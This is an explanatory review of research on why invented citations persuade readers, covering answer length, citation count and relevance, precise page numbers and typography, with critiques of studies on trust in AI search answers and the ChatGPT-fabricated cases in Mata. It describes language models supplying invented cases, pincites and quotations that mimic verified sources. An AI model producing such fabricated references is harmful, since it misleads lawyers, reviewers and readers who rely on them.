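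### Longer answers

Length is a different cue from ease, since a longer answer takes more work to read. A long answer may persuade because its length looks like effort or evidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked American adults to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. In the part of the study that varied length, 179 people each saw 40 questions. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words) and some with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

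Short explanations made people more confident than the bare phrase did, and long ones made them more confident still. The extra words did not help them judge which answers were right. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare phrase, which the researchers count as moderate evidence of no effect. With ordinary explanations they scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so those probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

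These participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to logic and reasoning questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had replaced the conclusion with a wrong one but left the reasoning intact. The participants recognised an estimated 54% of the wrong answers of medium length, but only 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

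The professionals' poor performance is more striking than the pattern by length, which comes from only seven wrong answers. Each of the three length groups had just two or three of them, so the difficulty of particular questions could explain the differences between groups. The longest answer had only 150 words.

In another recent experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), about 400 people talked with a chatbot whose answers varied in warmth and personal relevance. Neither the length nor the readability of the answers predicted how persuasive they were. The test was weak, though, because personal relevance added only 21 words, and both length and readability changed along with the features the researchers were studying. On present evidence, longer explanations probably do raise the confidence of people who cannot judge the content, but there is little evidence about people who can.

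Lawyers now receive very long answers from AI. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, found that experts' reference answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Most of the extra text was headings, uncontested legal elements and citation detail that the question did not require. Models that wrote more also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.7), although GPT-5.5 came second in accuracy with only about 990 words. It is therefore somewhat reasonable to trust models that write longer answers, but length is a poor way to judge a single answer.

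Training helps explain why chatbot answers are long. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites evidence that the automated judges developers use to score answers tend to prefer longer ones. It also cites work suggesting that models sometimes write more when they are uncertain. If they often do this, extra length could occasionally be a warning sign.

In an early study of AI search, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found that across four systems, the answers people rated as more useful had citations that were less likely to support the text. YouChat scored highest for both fluency (4.59) and usefulness (4.62), and Bing Chat lowest (4.40 and 4.34). The researchers suspected that systems which copied closely from web pages had accurate citations but less helpful answers. All four systems are long out of date, so the result is of historical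 interest.

### From trivia to reference lists

Almost all of these experiments asked people whether a statement was true or an answer was right. None asked them to judge whether a source exists, which is what a lawyer or peer reviewer has to do with a reference. The claim that easy reading helps fake citations survive review therefore depends on three untested assumptions: that ease affects belief in a source as it affects belief in a trivia claim, that it affects specialists reading about their own subject, and that it makes them less likely to look the source up. *Lost Before Translation* gives some reason to doubt the third, since greater credibility did little to change people's intentions in that study.

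The theories also disagree about whether a familiar format makes an invented citation more believable. A lawyer who has read thousands of citations in the form "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" takes in a new one with little effort. If ease alone makes a claim seem true, an invented citation in that form should seem more credible to the lawyer. The referential theory predicts no such benefit, because the lawyer has never seen anything that connects Varghese with China Southern Airlines. The evidence on repetition applies more directly to a fake that several papers have copied, since a researcher may already have seen the same invented title in other reference lists.

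The reviewer's purpose may matter more than the prose. LoDuca, who read for flow, resembles participants who did an unrelated task when they first saw the statements and later showed the full effect of repetition. That effect almost vanished among participants who judged truth from the start, and a reviewer who asks whether each reference is real is more like them. The comparison is loose, because a reviewer usually sees a reference only once.

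Researchers could test the effect of easily pronounced names by writing two versions of an invented reference, identical except that one credits Babeshko and the other Dherzhinsky. If the New Zealand result carried over in full, about five more readers in every hundred would accept the Babeshko version. But a reader skimming 60 references does not spend two seconds on each name. Specialists also get real information from names. Someone who recognises Weisz in an invented psychology reference is relying on knowledge that is usually sound, so the test would have to separate recognition from ease of pronunciation. Very ordinary names can also look suspicious, as "John Smith and Jane Doe" should have at NeurIPS.

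To run the test, researchers would mix the two versions with genuine references, let lawyers or peer reviewers look up whatever they liked, and record which references they accepted. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 55%, they would need about 1,560 independent judgements of each version. Measuring this one small cue would take more than 150 professionals if each judged 20 of the test references.

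## Do citations persuade by their presence and number?

A citation can persuade someone who never opens the source. It looks like evidence, and a writer who names a source seems willing to let readers check it. Psychologists have long studied when people accept signs like these instead of weighing what a message says. More recently, several teams have measured how much citations raise people's trust in AI-written answers.

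### When do people count arguments instead of weighing them?

In the early 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the merits of a message. People who are willing and able to do this judge a message mainly by the quality of its arguments. People who lack the interest, time or knowledge rely more on cues, such as the speaker's status or the number of arguments. Most readers fall between these extremes, and the same person may read one message closely and skim the next.

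Shelly Chaiken proposed the heuristic-systematic model in the same period. She described cues as rules of thumb that people have learned, such as "experts are usually right", and argued that people can apply them while also weighing the arguments. Her model includes a rule for how long people keep thinking. They continue only while

confidence they have < confidence they want.

Under Chaiken's rule, a citation can discourage checking by making the reader more confident in the claim. A reader who wants only moderate confidence may reach it on seeing the reference and read on, while one who needs to be certain would still look the source up.

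In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo tested whether the number of arguments could itself persuade people. Students read a proposal to make all final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Some learned that the exam would start soon enough to affect them, and others that it was years away. The proposal contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. The number of arguments mattered more to students with little at stake, and their quality mattered more to students who might have to take the exam.

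A second experiment compared three strong arguments with a longer message that added three weak ones. Students agreed more with the longer message only if they had little at stake. Adding invented cases to a few real ones is similar, and the theory predicts that it will impress only readers who aren't paying close attention.

Readers can judge the quality of an argument from the page, but to judge a citation, even an attentive reader has to open the source or already know it. Readers may therefore rely on presence and number more often with citations than Petty and Cacioppo's students did with arguments.

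### One citation or five

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations raise trust in a chatbot. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people online, and each person asked ten questions of their choice. GPT-4 answered, and the researchers cut each answer to three sentences. Roughly a third of the participants saw no citations, a third saw one per answer, and a third saw five.

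The researchers found the citations by running a Google search on the finished answer. Each citation appeared only as a number, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. For 87 of the 197 participants who saw citations, the software showed addresses from other people's questions, so the sources were unrelated to the answer.

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

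| Citations per answer | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust by 0.37 points (about 0.16 standard deviations), close to the effect of clear print on belief in trivia. Five citations did about as well as one, and the difference of 0.07 could easily be chance. Ding and colleagues had expected five to do better. They suggest one well-chosen citation may be enough to satisfy people.

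The paper's figures cast doubt on its abstract's claim that trust rose even when the citations were random. In a regression that adjusted for age, education and similar factors, valid citations added 0.394 points compared with no citations, and random ones scored 0.268 points lower than valid ones, so random citations added only 0.126 points. Ding and colleagues did not report a test of that difference, but with groups of this size its standard error would be about 0.1, so there may be no real effect. Participants who moved the mouse over a random citation rated the answer 7.55 on average, no higher than answers without citations.

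The penalty for random citations is also doubtful. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%. In the other 90%, valid and random citations looked the same. Random citations could therefore have lowered the overall average by 0.268 only if they lowered the average for checked answers by about 2.7 points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so those with valid citations would have had to average more than 10, the top of the scale. The researchers also looked for a drop in trust in later answers after people saw an irrelevant address, and did not find one. Most of the penalty probably comes from chance differences between the people in the two groups.

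Chance differences of this kind are more likely than the published error margins imply, because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent. If some people are simply more trusting than others, the true variance of the estimates is larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people. Ding and colleagues do not report ρ. If it were 0.3, the factor would be 3.7 and the standard errors would nearly double. The benefit of having citations would still be statistically significant, but the penalty for random ones would not.

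The 10% figure for checking probably overestimates how many people consulted a source. Hovering over a citation number revealed only an address, and some participants may have done it by accident. Among people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one, but five numbers are also easier to hover over by accident.

People put less trust in the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trusting someone means being willing not to monitor them. The experiment can't show whether checking made people sceptical or sceptical people were more likely to check.

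### Broken and irrelevant links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with links that participants could open. Their 4,927 participants matched the American adult population in gender and ethnicity and roughly in age. Each person rated answers to the same nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The answers came from the AI summaries in Google Search, with identical wording for everyone. One group saw the answers alone and another saw them with links to sources. Trust was the average of five seven-point ratings, such as how accurate and how complete the answer seemed.

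Links raised trust by 0.091 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and made people slightly more willing to share the answer with a friend. By the standard test, chance alone would produce such a gain in trust less than 0.1% of the time. When the researchers instead estimated this by reshuffling the group assignments 500 times, the figure was 3%. The effect is probably real, but it is small and less certain than the standard test suggests.

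To test whether the links had to work and be relevant, Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the answers with a dead link or a link to an irrelevant page. Answers with a faulty link scored 0.021 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.01, so one faulty link might cancel up to half the benefit of having links, or none of it.

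Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. This conclusion is somewhat broader than their test, in which every answer with invalid links also contained working ones. The test does resemble the court filings and conference papers that contain a few invented references among many real ones.

Two of Google's answers already had faults, so the researchers left them out of this comparison. The answer on how governments fight inflation recommended higher spending and lower tax rates, which are remedies for deflation. Its citation was misattributed, as the article's title, "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", shows. Links still significantly raised trust on this question, one of only three where they did.

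People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each question on average, with most of the extra time on the first three questions. People who saw a faulty link at the start did not give lower ratings, though Li and Aral had suspected they would be the most likely to notice. Links had more influence on people without a college degree and on people who did not work in technology. How often someone used AI made no significant difference.

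Another group saw answers with statements highlighted in green where Google had found similar content elsewhere, and in orange where it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, a larger change than links produced. Trust was 0.338 points lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both colours. If about half the highlighted answers had only orange, those answers account for nearly all the loss, and highlighting in both colours barely changed trust.

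Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether it signals high or low confidence. But nobody saw only the green highlighting that signaled high confidence, so the experiment can't show what a sign of confidence does by itself. The fall in trust was also partly justified, because the researchers had used orange to mark claims that other web pages contradicted. People responded to a warning they could see without effort, but not to a dead link they could discover only by clicking.

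### Votes between two answers

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where users ask a question, see side-by-side answers from two unnamed AI models with web search, and can vote for the better one. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries.

They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. In simplified form,

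chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*d* + β*x*)),

where *d* is the difference in the two models' general strength and *x* is the difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, on a standardised scale. The coefficient β measures how closely votes follow that feature. The last column of the table applies the formula to two equally strong models whose answers differ by one unit.

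| Feature of the answer | β | Chance of winning with one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict the claim | not significant | not calculated |

Users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues warn that this is a correlation. Longer answers tend to make more claims, so they have room for more citations of every kind. The researchers do not report controlling for length when they compared supporting with irrelevant citations, so both associations may partly reflect a preference for long answers.

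The figures on relevance also rest on far less data than the headline total. The researchers used a language model to read the cited pages and classify each citation, but they covered only about 800 conversations because running the model was expensive and some pages were hard to collect. Users could reasonably miss some of the citations classified as irrelevant, because the cited page covered a related subject or the claim differed only subtly from the source. The non-significant coefficient for contradicting citations does not show that users noticed the contradictions.

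The number of citations was most strongly associated with preference when users asked for analysis, such as a comparison of arguments. It had no significant association when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with fixing a program. This may be because users can try practical advice but have little else to judge an analysis by. That explanation would fit the dual-process models, although the researchers did not test it.

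### Why the results differ

The studies appear to disagree about the number of citations and about their relevance.

| Study | What people did | Number of citations | Relevance of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | rated answers one at a time, always with the same number of citations | five no better than one | random ones trusted slightly less |
| Li and Aral | rated identical text with or without links | not tested | one faulty link made no clear difference |
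| Miroyan and colleagues | chose between two different answers | more citations preferred | irrelevant ones did almost as well |

The studies probably disagree about the number of citations because their designs differed. Participants who always saw five citations in the trust experiment had nothing to compare them with and may not have thought of five as many, while users in the voting study saw two answers side by side and could notice that one had more. The answers in the voting study also differed in content and length, so users may have liked the fuller answer rather than its citations. In the trust experiment, every answer had at most three sentences, which left little for four extra citations to support.

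That experiment also can't rule out a modest benefit from the extra citations. The gap between one citation and five has a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.13 to +0.26 points, which would be wider if it accounted for each person giving several ratings. The top of that range is more than half the gain from the first citation.

The studies disagree less about relevance than they seem to. Apart from the doubtful penalty for random citations, all three suggest that people who don't open a source respond to a bad citation much as they do to a good one. When the citation is only a numeral, they have little way to tell the difference.

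All three studies also had people judge answers in conditions where the dual-process models predict that cues will matter. Participants in the two experiments received a flat payment of two dollars or a little more, and lost nothing if they trusted a wrong answer. The voters were volunteers who had asked their own questions, so they presumably cared somewhat about the answers, but they lost nothing by voting wrongly. None of the studies recruited experts to judge answers in their own field.

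### When sources expose a wrong answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied a task closer to a reviewer's. They asked 308 American adults difficult factual questions, mostly yes-or-no, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. Each participant had help from a fictional AI model called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

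| What came with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, by ten percentage points without an explanation and six with one. They also made people more likely to accept a right answer. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. When Theta offered no support, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

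This result seems to contradict the trust studies, perhaps because the sources were different. Kim and colleagues took theirs from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and checked that they were real and relevant. These sources were mostly accurate, so they tended to contradict Theta when it was wrong. Forty-five participants wrote that they had overruled Theta because the linked sources contradicted it.

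Readers can't correct themselves in this way when a citation is invented, because there is no source to read. A reader who looks for it learns only that the search failed, and may think the problem was the search rather than the citation.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. The table below covers only the questions on which Theta was wrong.

| Sources | Right answers from participants |
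|---|---|
| None provided | 19.5% |
| Provided but not opened | 24.2% |
| Opened | 37.0% |

People opened a source for a quarter of these questions, and those questions account for a little over half of the overall improvement. Because people chose whether to click, those who did may also have been more careful in other ways. Still, 63% of the people who opened a source gave the wrong answer, and opening a page doesn't necessarily mean checking whether it supports the claim.

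Sources also raised confidence when they shouldn't have. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants with sources rated their confidence in their final answer at 5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 for those without. Sources therefore made participants as a group less likely to be wrong but more confident. An experiment that measures only trust will show the added confidence but not the corrections.

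Some participants said the links made Theta more credible, and 29 said they had rejected an answer because it had no sources. A missing citation made these people suspicious. An invented citation removes that reason for suspicion, which fits the idea of truth-default.

Participants were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations did so. The one about Brazil, for example, gave population figures that put the country at about half of the continent's total. Participants agreed with 70% of the contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers did not plan the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier in other ways. Readers of the first filing in *Mata* had no such warning, because they never saw the full text of Varghese.

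### From online volunteers to professional reviewers

These experiments measure the effect of adding citations to an answer that had none. Lawyers and peer reviewers rarely face that situation, because briefs and papers already have citations. The mere presence of references should therefore do little to persuade them, although their absence would be alarming. The number may matter more. Lawyers often list several cases for one point, but none of the four studies included an experiment on professionals that could show whether they take such a list as stronger support.

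A long list of citations can also keep a fake from being caught without persuading anyone, because it takes more work to check. Larry Mason gave that excuse for the 58 cases in the Chicago Housing Authority's brief. Participants who saw five citations were more likely to check at least one than participants who saw only one, but checking one citation in a long list rarely finds the fake.

Having more at stake doesn't necessarily make professionals less likely to accept fabricated citations. Chaiken's rule predicts that a lawyer who could face sanctions will want more confidence than an online volunteer, and so will check more. But both dual-process models require ability as well as motivation, and Schwartz and Feldman both had limited access to legal databases. High stakes also don't help if the reviewer believes somebody else has already checked, because under Chaiken's rule that belief,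 like a citation, supplies the confidence the reviewer wants before anyone has opened a source.

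## Do exact figures and page numbers make a source more believable?

Every citation in a brief or reference list includes exact details, such as a volume, a page and a year. Readers have some reason to trust exact details, because in ordinary conversation people rarely give more detail than they can back up. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, give the example of a friend driving over from another city. If she says she will arrive in two hours, nobody minds if she takes two and a half, but if she says 115 minutes and is half an hour late, the person waiting may start to worry.

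In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described the assumptions behind such reactions. He proposed that cooperative speakers follow four maxims: they say only what they know to be true (quality), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), keep to what is relevant (relation) and make themselves easy to understand (manner). Listeners who expect this can draw conclusions from a speaker's wording:

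1. The friend said "115 minutes" when she could have said "two hours".
2. A cooperative speaker doesn't give more detail than she knows to be true.
3. She therefore probably has grounds for the exact figure, such as a route planner.

Zhang and Schwarz argue that people rely on these inferences most when they can't ask the speaker what she meant. Someone reading a brief or a manuscript usually can't ask the writer.

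### Precise answers seem confident

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer (2014) tested whether people seem more confident when they give precise numbers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers read other people's supposed answers to geography questions and estimated how confident each person had been. They judged people who answered "20.85 miles" to be more confident than people who answered "21 miles".

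In a second experiment, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of products with suggestions from an audience, as on a game show. Some audience members suggested round figures such as $60, and others more precise ones such as $63. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that when participants chose advisers for later rounds, they preferred those who had given more precise figures. This result is more relevant to citations than the first, because participants were choosing whom to rely on.

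Their preference had some basis. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's estimates of uncertain quantities tended to be more accurate when they had more significant figures. The number of figures also provided information about the estimates that people's own confidence ratings did not.

The appeal of exact numbers is hard to explain by ease of reading. As *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* notes, people process round numbers faster, so a theory based on ease predicts that they would prefer round numbers. If exact figures do make a citation more believable, it is probably because of what readers infer about the writer.

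### The speaker has to be in a position to know

Zhang and Schwarz tested the inference by keeping a quantity the same and changing its unit. They told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked them to circle the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The average gap between the two dates was 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". Smaller units also affected choices. When participants were asked to rent a GPS device for a 90-minute hike in difficult terrain, 57% chose the cheaper one if its battery was described as lasting "up to 120 minutes", but only 26% did if the description was "up to 2 hours".

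If people reason as Grice described, a fine unit should impress them only when the speaker could plausibly know the answer that precisely. Zhang and Schwarz gave 128 people a news report that a car maker would release a new model in either "2 years" or "104 weeks". Half read that the date came from the company's chief research officer, who had a reputation for good planning, and half that it was a rumour from a fan website. Participants then estimated how late the car might be. With the officer as the source, they expected a delay of 17.6 months for "2 years" and 9.6 months for "104 weeks". With the website, they expected 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

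In a third test, 65 people imagined that a power company had promised to end a blackout within "4 days" or "96 hours". The unit mattered if the company had a trustworthy record, but not if it had repeatedly falsified its financial reports.

Zhang and Schwarz conclude that doubt about the speaker eliminates the effect. Their evidence is reasonable but thin. The website group in the car experiment still expected a somewhat shorter delay for "104 weeks", and the test of whether the source changed the effect on expected delays narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.08). A separate question about whether the launch would happen on time gave a clearer result. The researchers also note that they told participants outright that the source was ignorant or dishonest, so the experiments can't show how readily people notice this for themselves.

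This matters for invented citations because a partner or judge usually assumes that a lawyer found the cases, and so treats the volume and page numbers as if they came from someone like the research officer. If the reader knew that a language model had written them without a search tool, the fan website would be a better comparison. But knowing the origin may not be enough to make a reader doubt the citations. Schwartz knew that ChatGPT had supplied his cases, yet he told the court that their detailed facts had helped to convince him.

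### Precision can also make people suspicious

Exact figures sometimes make a source less believable. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, people found a computer's estimate of their health risk less believable when it had more decimal places. Perhaps they doubted that anyone could calculate such a risk so precisely. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten's congruence principle, which holds that an estimate should be only as precise as the subject allows, and that an exact prediction of something nobody can calculate makes the speaker less credible.

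Experts may be quicker to notice such a mismatch. In *The too-much precision effect*, Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) studied opening prices in negotiations, which tend to pull later offers towards them. All 49 earlier studies they knew of had found a stronger pull from more precise prices, but almost all had tested amateurs. Across five experiments with 1,320 people, the researchers compared amateurs with estate agents, jewellers, car dealers and recruiters.

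In the first experiment, a house had an asking price of €980,000 or a more exact price close to it, up to figures such as €978,781.63. Amateurs were willing to pay more as the price gained digits, from about €602,000 with two exact digits to €779,000 with eight, according to the fitted line. The curve for estate agents, in thousands of euros, was

highest price they would pay = 481 + 101.3*d* − 10.55*d*²,

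where *d* is the number of exact digits. It peaks at *d* = 101.3 / (2 × 10.55), or about five digits. The fitted price rises from €641,000 at two digits to about €724,000 at five, then falls to €616,000 at eight.

The car experiment also tested a remedy. Mechanics and salespeople, who had similar experience with cars but very different experience selling them, said how much they would pay for a used Peugeot. Some of those who saw the most exact price also read that the seller had adjusted an expert's valuation for inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use.

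| Seller's opening price | Mechanics would pay | Salespeople would pay |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| The same exact prices, with the explanation | €24,222 | €23,350 |

The exact price backfired with the salespeople unless it came with a reason. This was because experts rated a seller who named an extremely exact price as less competent, and giving a reason restored their opinion of the seller.

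The result is fairly strong. The difference between the experts' curve and the amateurs' fell just short of statistical significance in each of the first two experiments, but it was clear when the researchers pooled all five. They could not randomly assign expertise, and the first experiments can't separate negotiating skill from knowledge of prices. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, a pre-registered replication with estate agents, was designed to separate the two. This matters for citations because every lawyer knows what a citation looks like, but few know a particular unpublished ruling.

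Experts probably don't react to exact page numbers as they do to exact prices. Loschelder and colleagues expect exact prices to backfire with experts only where round numbers are the norm, and suggest that this may not happen in share trading, where prices always have many digits. Citations are similar, since nobody rounds page 1339 to 1300, and citation rules give the writer a reason to be exact, much as the seller's explanation did. A lawyer might well distrust a brief that put the chance of success at 83.46%, but would expect a citation to include a volume number and worry if it were missing.

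*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective people tend to see a very confident forecaster as incompetent, unless the situation seems to justify certainty. This finding has limited relevance to page numbers, because they are a matter of record and certainty about them seems justified.

### What exact details used to show

An honest writer has to get each exact detail from somewhere, and some are much harder to get without opening the source than others.

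| Detail | Where an honest writer gets it | What it used to suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and first page | the source, a database or another author's references | the source exists |
| Docket number | the ruling or the court's records | there is a lawsuit with a file |
| DOI | the publisher's page or a ready-made reference | a publisher registered the work |
| Pincite | the page with the relevant passage | the writer found that passage |
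| Quotation marks | the text itself | the writer had the words in view |

Any of these details could come second-hand, and authors copied one another's references long before chatbots. But a pincite or a quotation at least suggested that somebody had opened the source. Its value as evidence depends on how often people who had not opened the source would have given it:

odds after seeing the detail = odds before × (share of writers who opened the source and give the detail ÷ share who did not open it and give it anyway).

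Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a writer opened the source they cite. If 90% of writers who opened the source give a page number and only 10% of the others do, seeing a page number should raise the reader's estimate to 97%. Now suppose the others use a language model that adds a page number 90% of the time. Page numbers are then equally common in both groups, so seeing one should leave the estimate at 80%. A reader who still assumes the old rates will think about 3% of citations with page numbers come from writers who never opened the source, when the true figure is 20%.

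A model needs only a few more tokens to add a pincite, the specific page a citation refers to. Grice's second step fails because a model without access to the source can still supply as much detail as the format calls for. Quotation marks have lost even more of their value as evidence, since they used to be the strongest sign that a writer had the text. Feldman's brief in *Flycatcher* put quotation marks around words that did not appear in the cited cases.

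Exact details are still evidence that a source is real once somebody has confirmed them. A quotation that matches the ruling on the cited page shows that the writer, or software with access to the ruling, copied it from a real text.

### Easier to check, but perhaps less often checked

The exact details that make a fake look real also make it easier to disprove. If a brief mentioned only "an Eleventh Circuit ruling from 2019 on airline bankruptcy", a sceptic would have to search that court's rulings for the year and could still wonder whether they had missed it. The Varghese citation gives a volume and page, and a reader who looks there finds a different ruling.

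A reader can check a DOI in seconds, but checking a specific page number or a quotation requires the full text. So when the source is real, the details that best suggest the writer has read it are the slowest to check.

A reader who weighed costs and benefits would look a citation up whenever

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that it is false, *L* the loss from relying on it and *c* the cost of looking. Suppose that relying on a fake would cost a lawyer 1,000 minutes of extra work. If a vague reference takes 20 minutes to trace, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a fake is above 2%. If an exact one takes a minute, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Exact details would have to make the lawyer 20 times less suspicious before it made sense to check less often.

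By this calculation, precision should make people check more. But LoDuca, by his own account, never suspected the cases in *Mata*, so he didn't check them. Readers who see no chance that a citation is fake won't check it, however easy checking is. An exact citation may help to maintain this truth-default, the assumption that what we are told is true, by giving readers no reason to doubt it.

### How to test it on citations

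None of these researchers varied the precision of a citation, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. Removing the volume and page numbers from some citations would give misleading results, because lawyers would treat the missing numbers as a mistake and the experiment would measure their reaction to an error.

Pincites, which give the exact page that supports a point, offer a cleaner test because lawyers often leave them out. Researchers could write a brief that mixes genuine and invented cases, all cited with a volume and starting page, and add pincites to a random half of the genuine cases and a random half of the invented ones. Checking whether a case exists would take the same effort with or without a pincite, so any difference in how often lawyers looked the cases up would come from what the pincite led them to believe. Another version could replace paraphrases with quotations.

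The researchers would also tell half the lawyers that a colleague had written the brief and the other half that a chatbot had. If Zhang and Schwarz are right about why precision works, pincites should reduce look-ups mainly among the lawyers told that a colleague wrote it. If they reduced look-ups equally in both groups, lawyers would be responding to the appearance of detail, regardless of who they were told wrote the brief.

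The researchers would need about 290 independent judgements of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in look-ups from 30% to 20%. They would need more if each lawyer judged several citations. They should also ask lawyers with no access to a database how likely each case is to be real. Otherwise, a fall in look-ups could mean either that the pincite made the case more believable or that the lawyers thought somebody had already read it.

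## Do layout and typography make a document more believable?

Readers see a document's layout before they read its details. A brief with a court caption and numbered headings, or a paper in two neat columns, looks like the work of competent professionals. Researchers have tested whether appearance changes what people believe, mostly with websites, news articles and advertisements. Some of the best-known effects shrank or disappeared when other teams repeated the experiments.

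### How people judge websites

In the summer of 2002, B.J. Fogg's team at Stanford University asked 2,684 people to each judge the credibility of two live websites on the same kind of subject, such as health or travel. The team sorted the 2,440 comments they wrote about 100 sites (Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues, 2002, *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*). A single comment could mention several features.

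| Feature | Share of comments that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Look of the design | 46.1% |
| Structure of the information | 28.5% |
| Focus of the information | 25.1% |
| Accuracy | 14.3% |
| Name and reputation | 14.1% |
| Tone of the writing | 9.0% |
| Privacy policy | under 1% |

The "look" category covered layout, typography, font size and colour. People mentioned it most often for finance sites (54.6%) and least often for non-profit sites (39.4%). In a poll earlier that year, American internet users said that details such as a privacy policy were vital to a site's credibility, but hardly anyone mentioned a privacy policy when judging a real site.

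The report's summary describes the 46.1% as a share of consumers, but it is a share of comments. The figure measures what people noticed, which may differ from what changed their minds. The researchers did not vary any site's design, and a well-funded organisation may have both a better-looking site and better information. In a parallel study by the design firm Sliced Bread Design, 15 health and finance experts judged sites in their own fields. They cared far less about appearance than consumers did, and more about the depth and quality of the information.

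### Morris's typeface test

Errol Morris, a documentary film-maker, tested the effect of appearance by showing people the same words in different typefaces. In July 2012 he published a quiz on *The New York Times* website called "Are You an Optimist or a Pessimist?" Respondents read a short passage, said whether they agreed with a statement about it and rated their confidence. The website showed the passage in one of six typefaces, chosen at random: Baskerville, Computer Modern, Georgia, Helvetica, Trebuchet or Comic Sans. Pentagram, the design firm that later reprinted Morris's account as a book, says more than 45,000 people responded without really understanding the quiz's purpose. The Architect's Newspaper (2015) reports that only one respondent wrote to Morris to say they had noticed the difference in typeface.

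Readers were most likely to agree when the passage was in Baskerville, a traditional book typeface. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Typography of Authority* (2012) gives the p-value, 0.0068, but not the size of the effect. A rough size follows from the number of usable responses, which *Baskerville bulls—t*, a thread on a typography forum, puts at 45,524. Split evenly, that is about 7,587 for Baskerville and 37,937 for the other five typefaces together. If the analysis compared the share of readers who agreed in these two groups, the standard error of the difference was at most

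0.5 × √(1/7,587 + 1/37,937) = 0.0063,

or 0.63 percentage points. A p-value of 0.0068 corresponds to about 2.7 standard errors, so the gap was about 1.7 points. Baskerville would have won over one or two more readers in every hundred.

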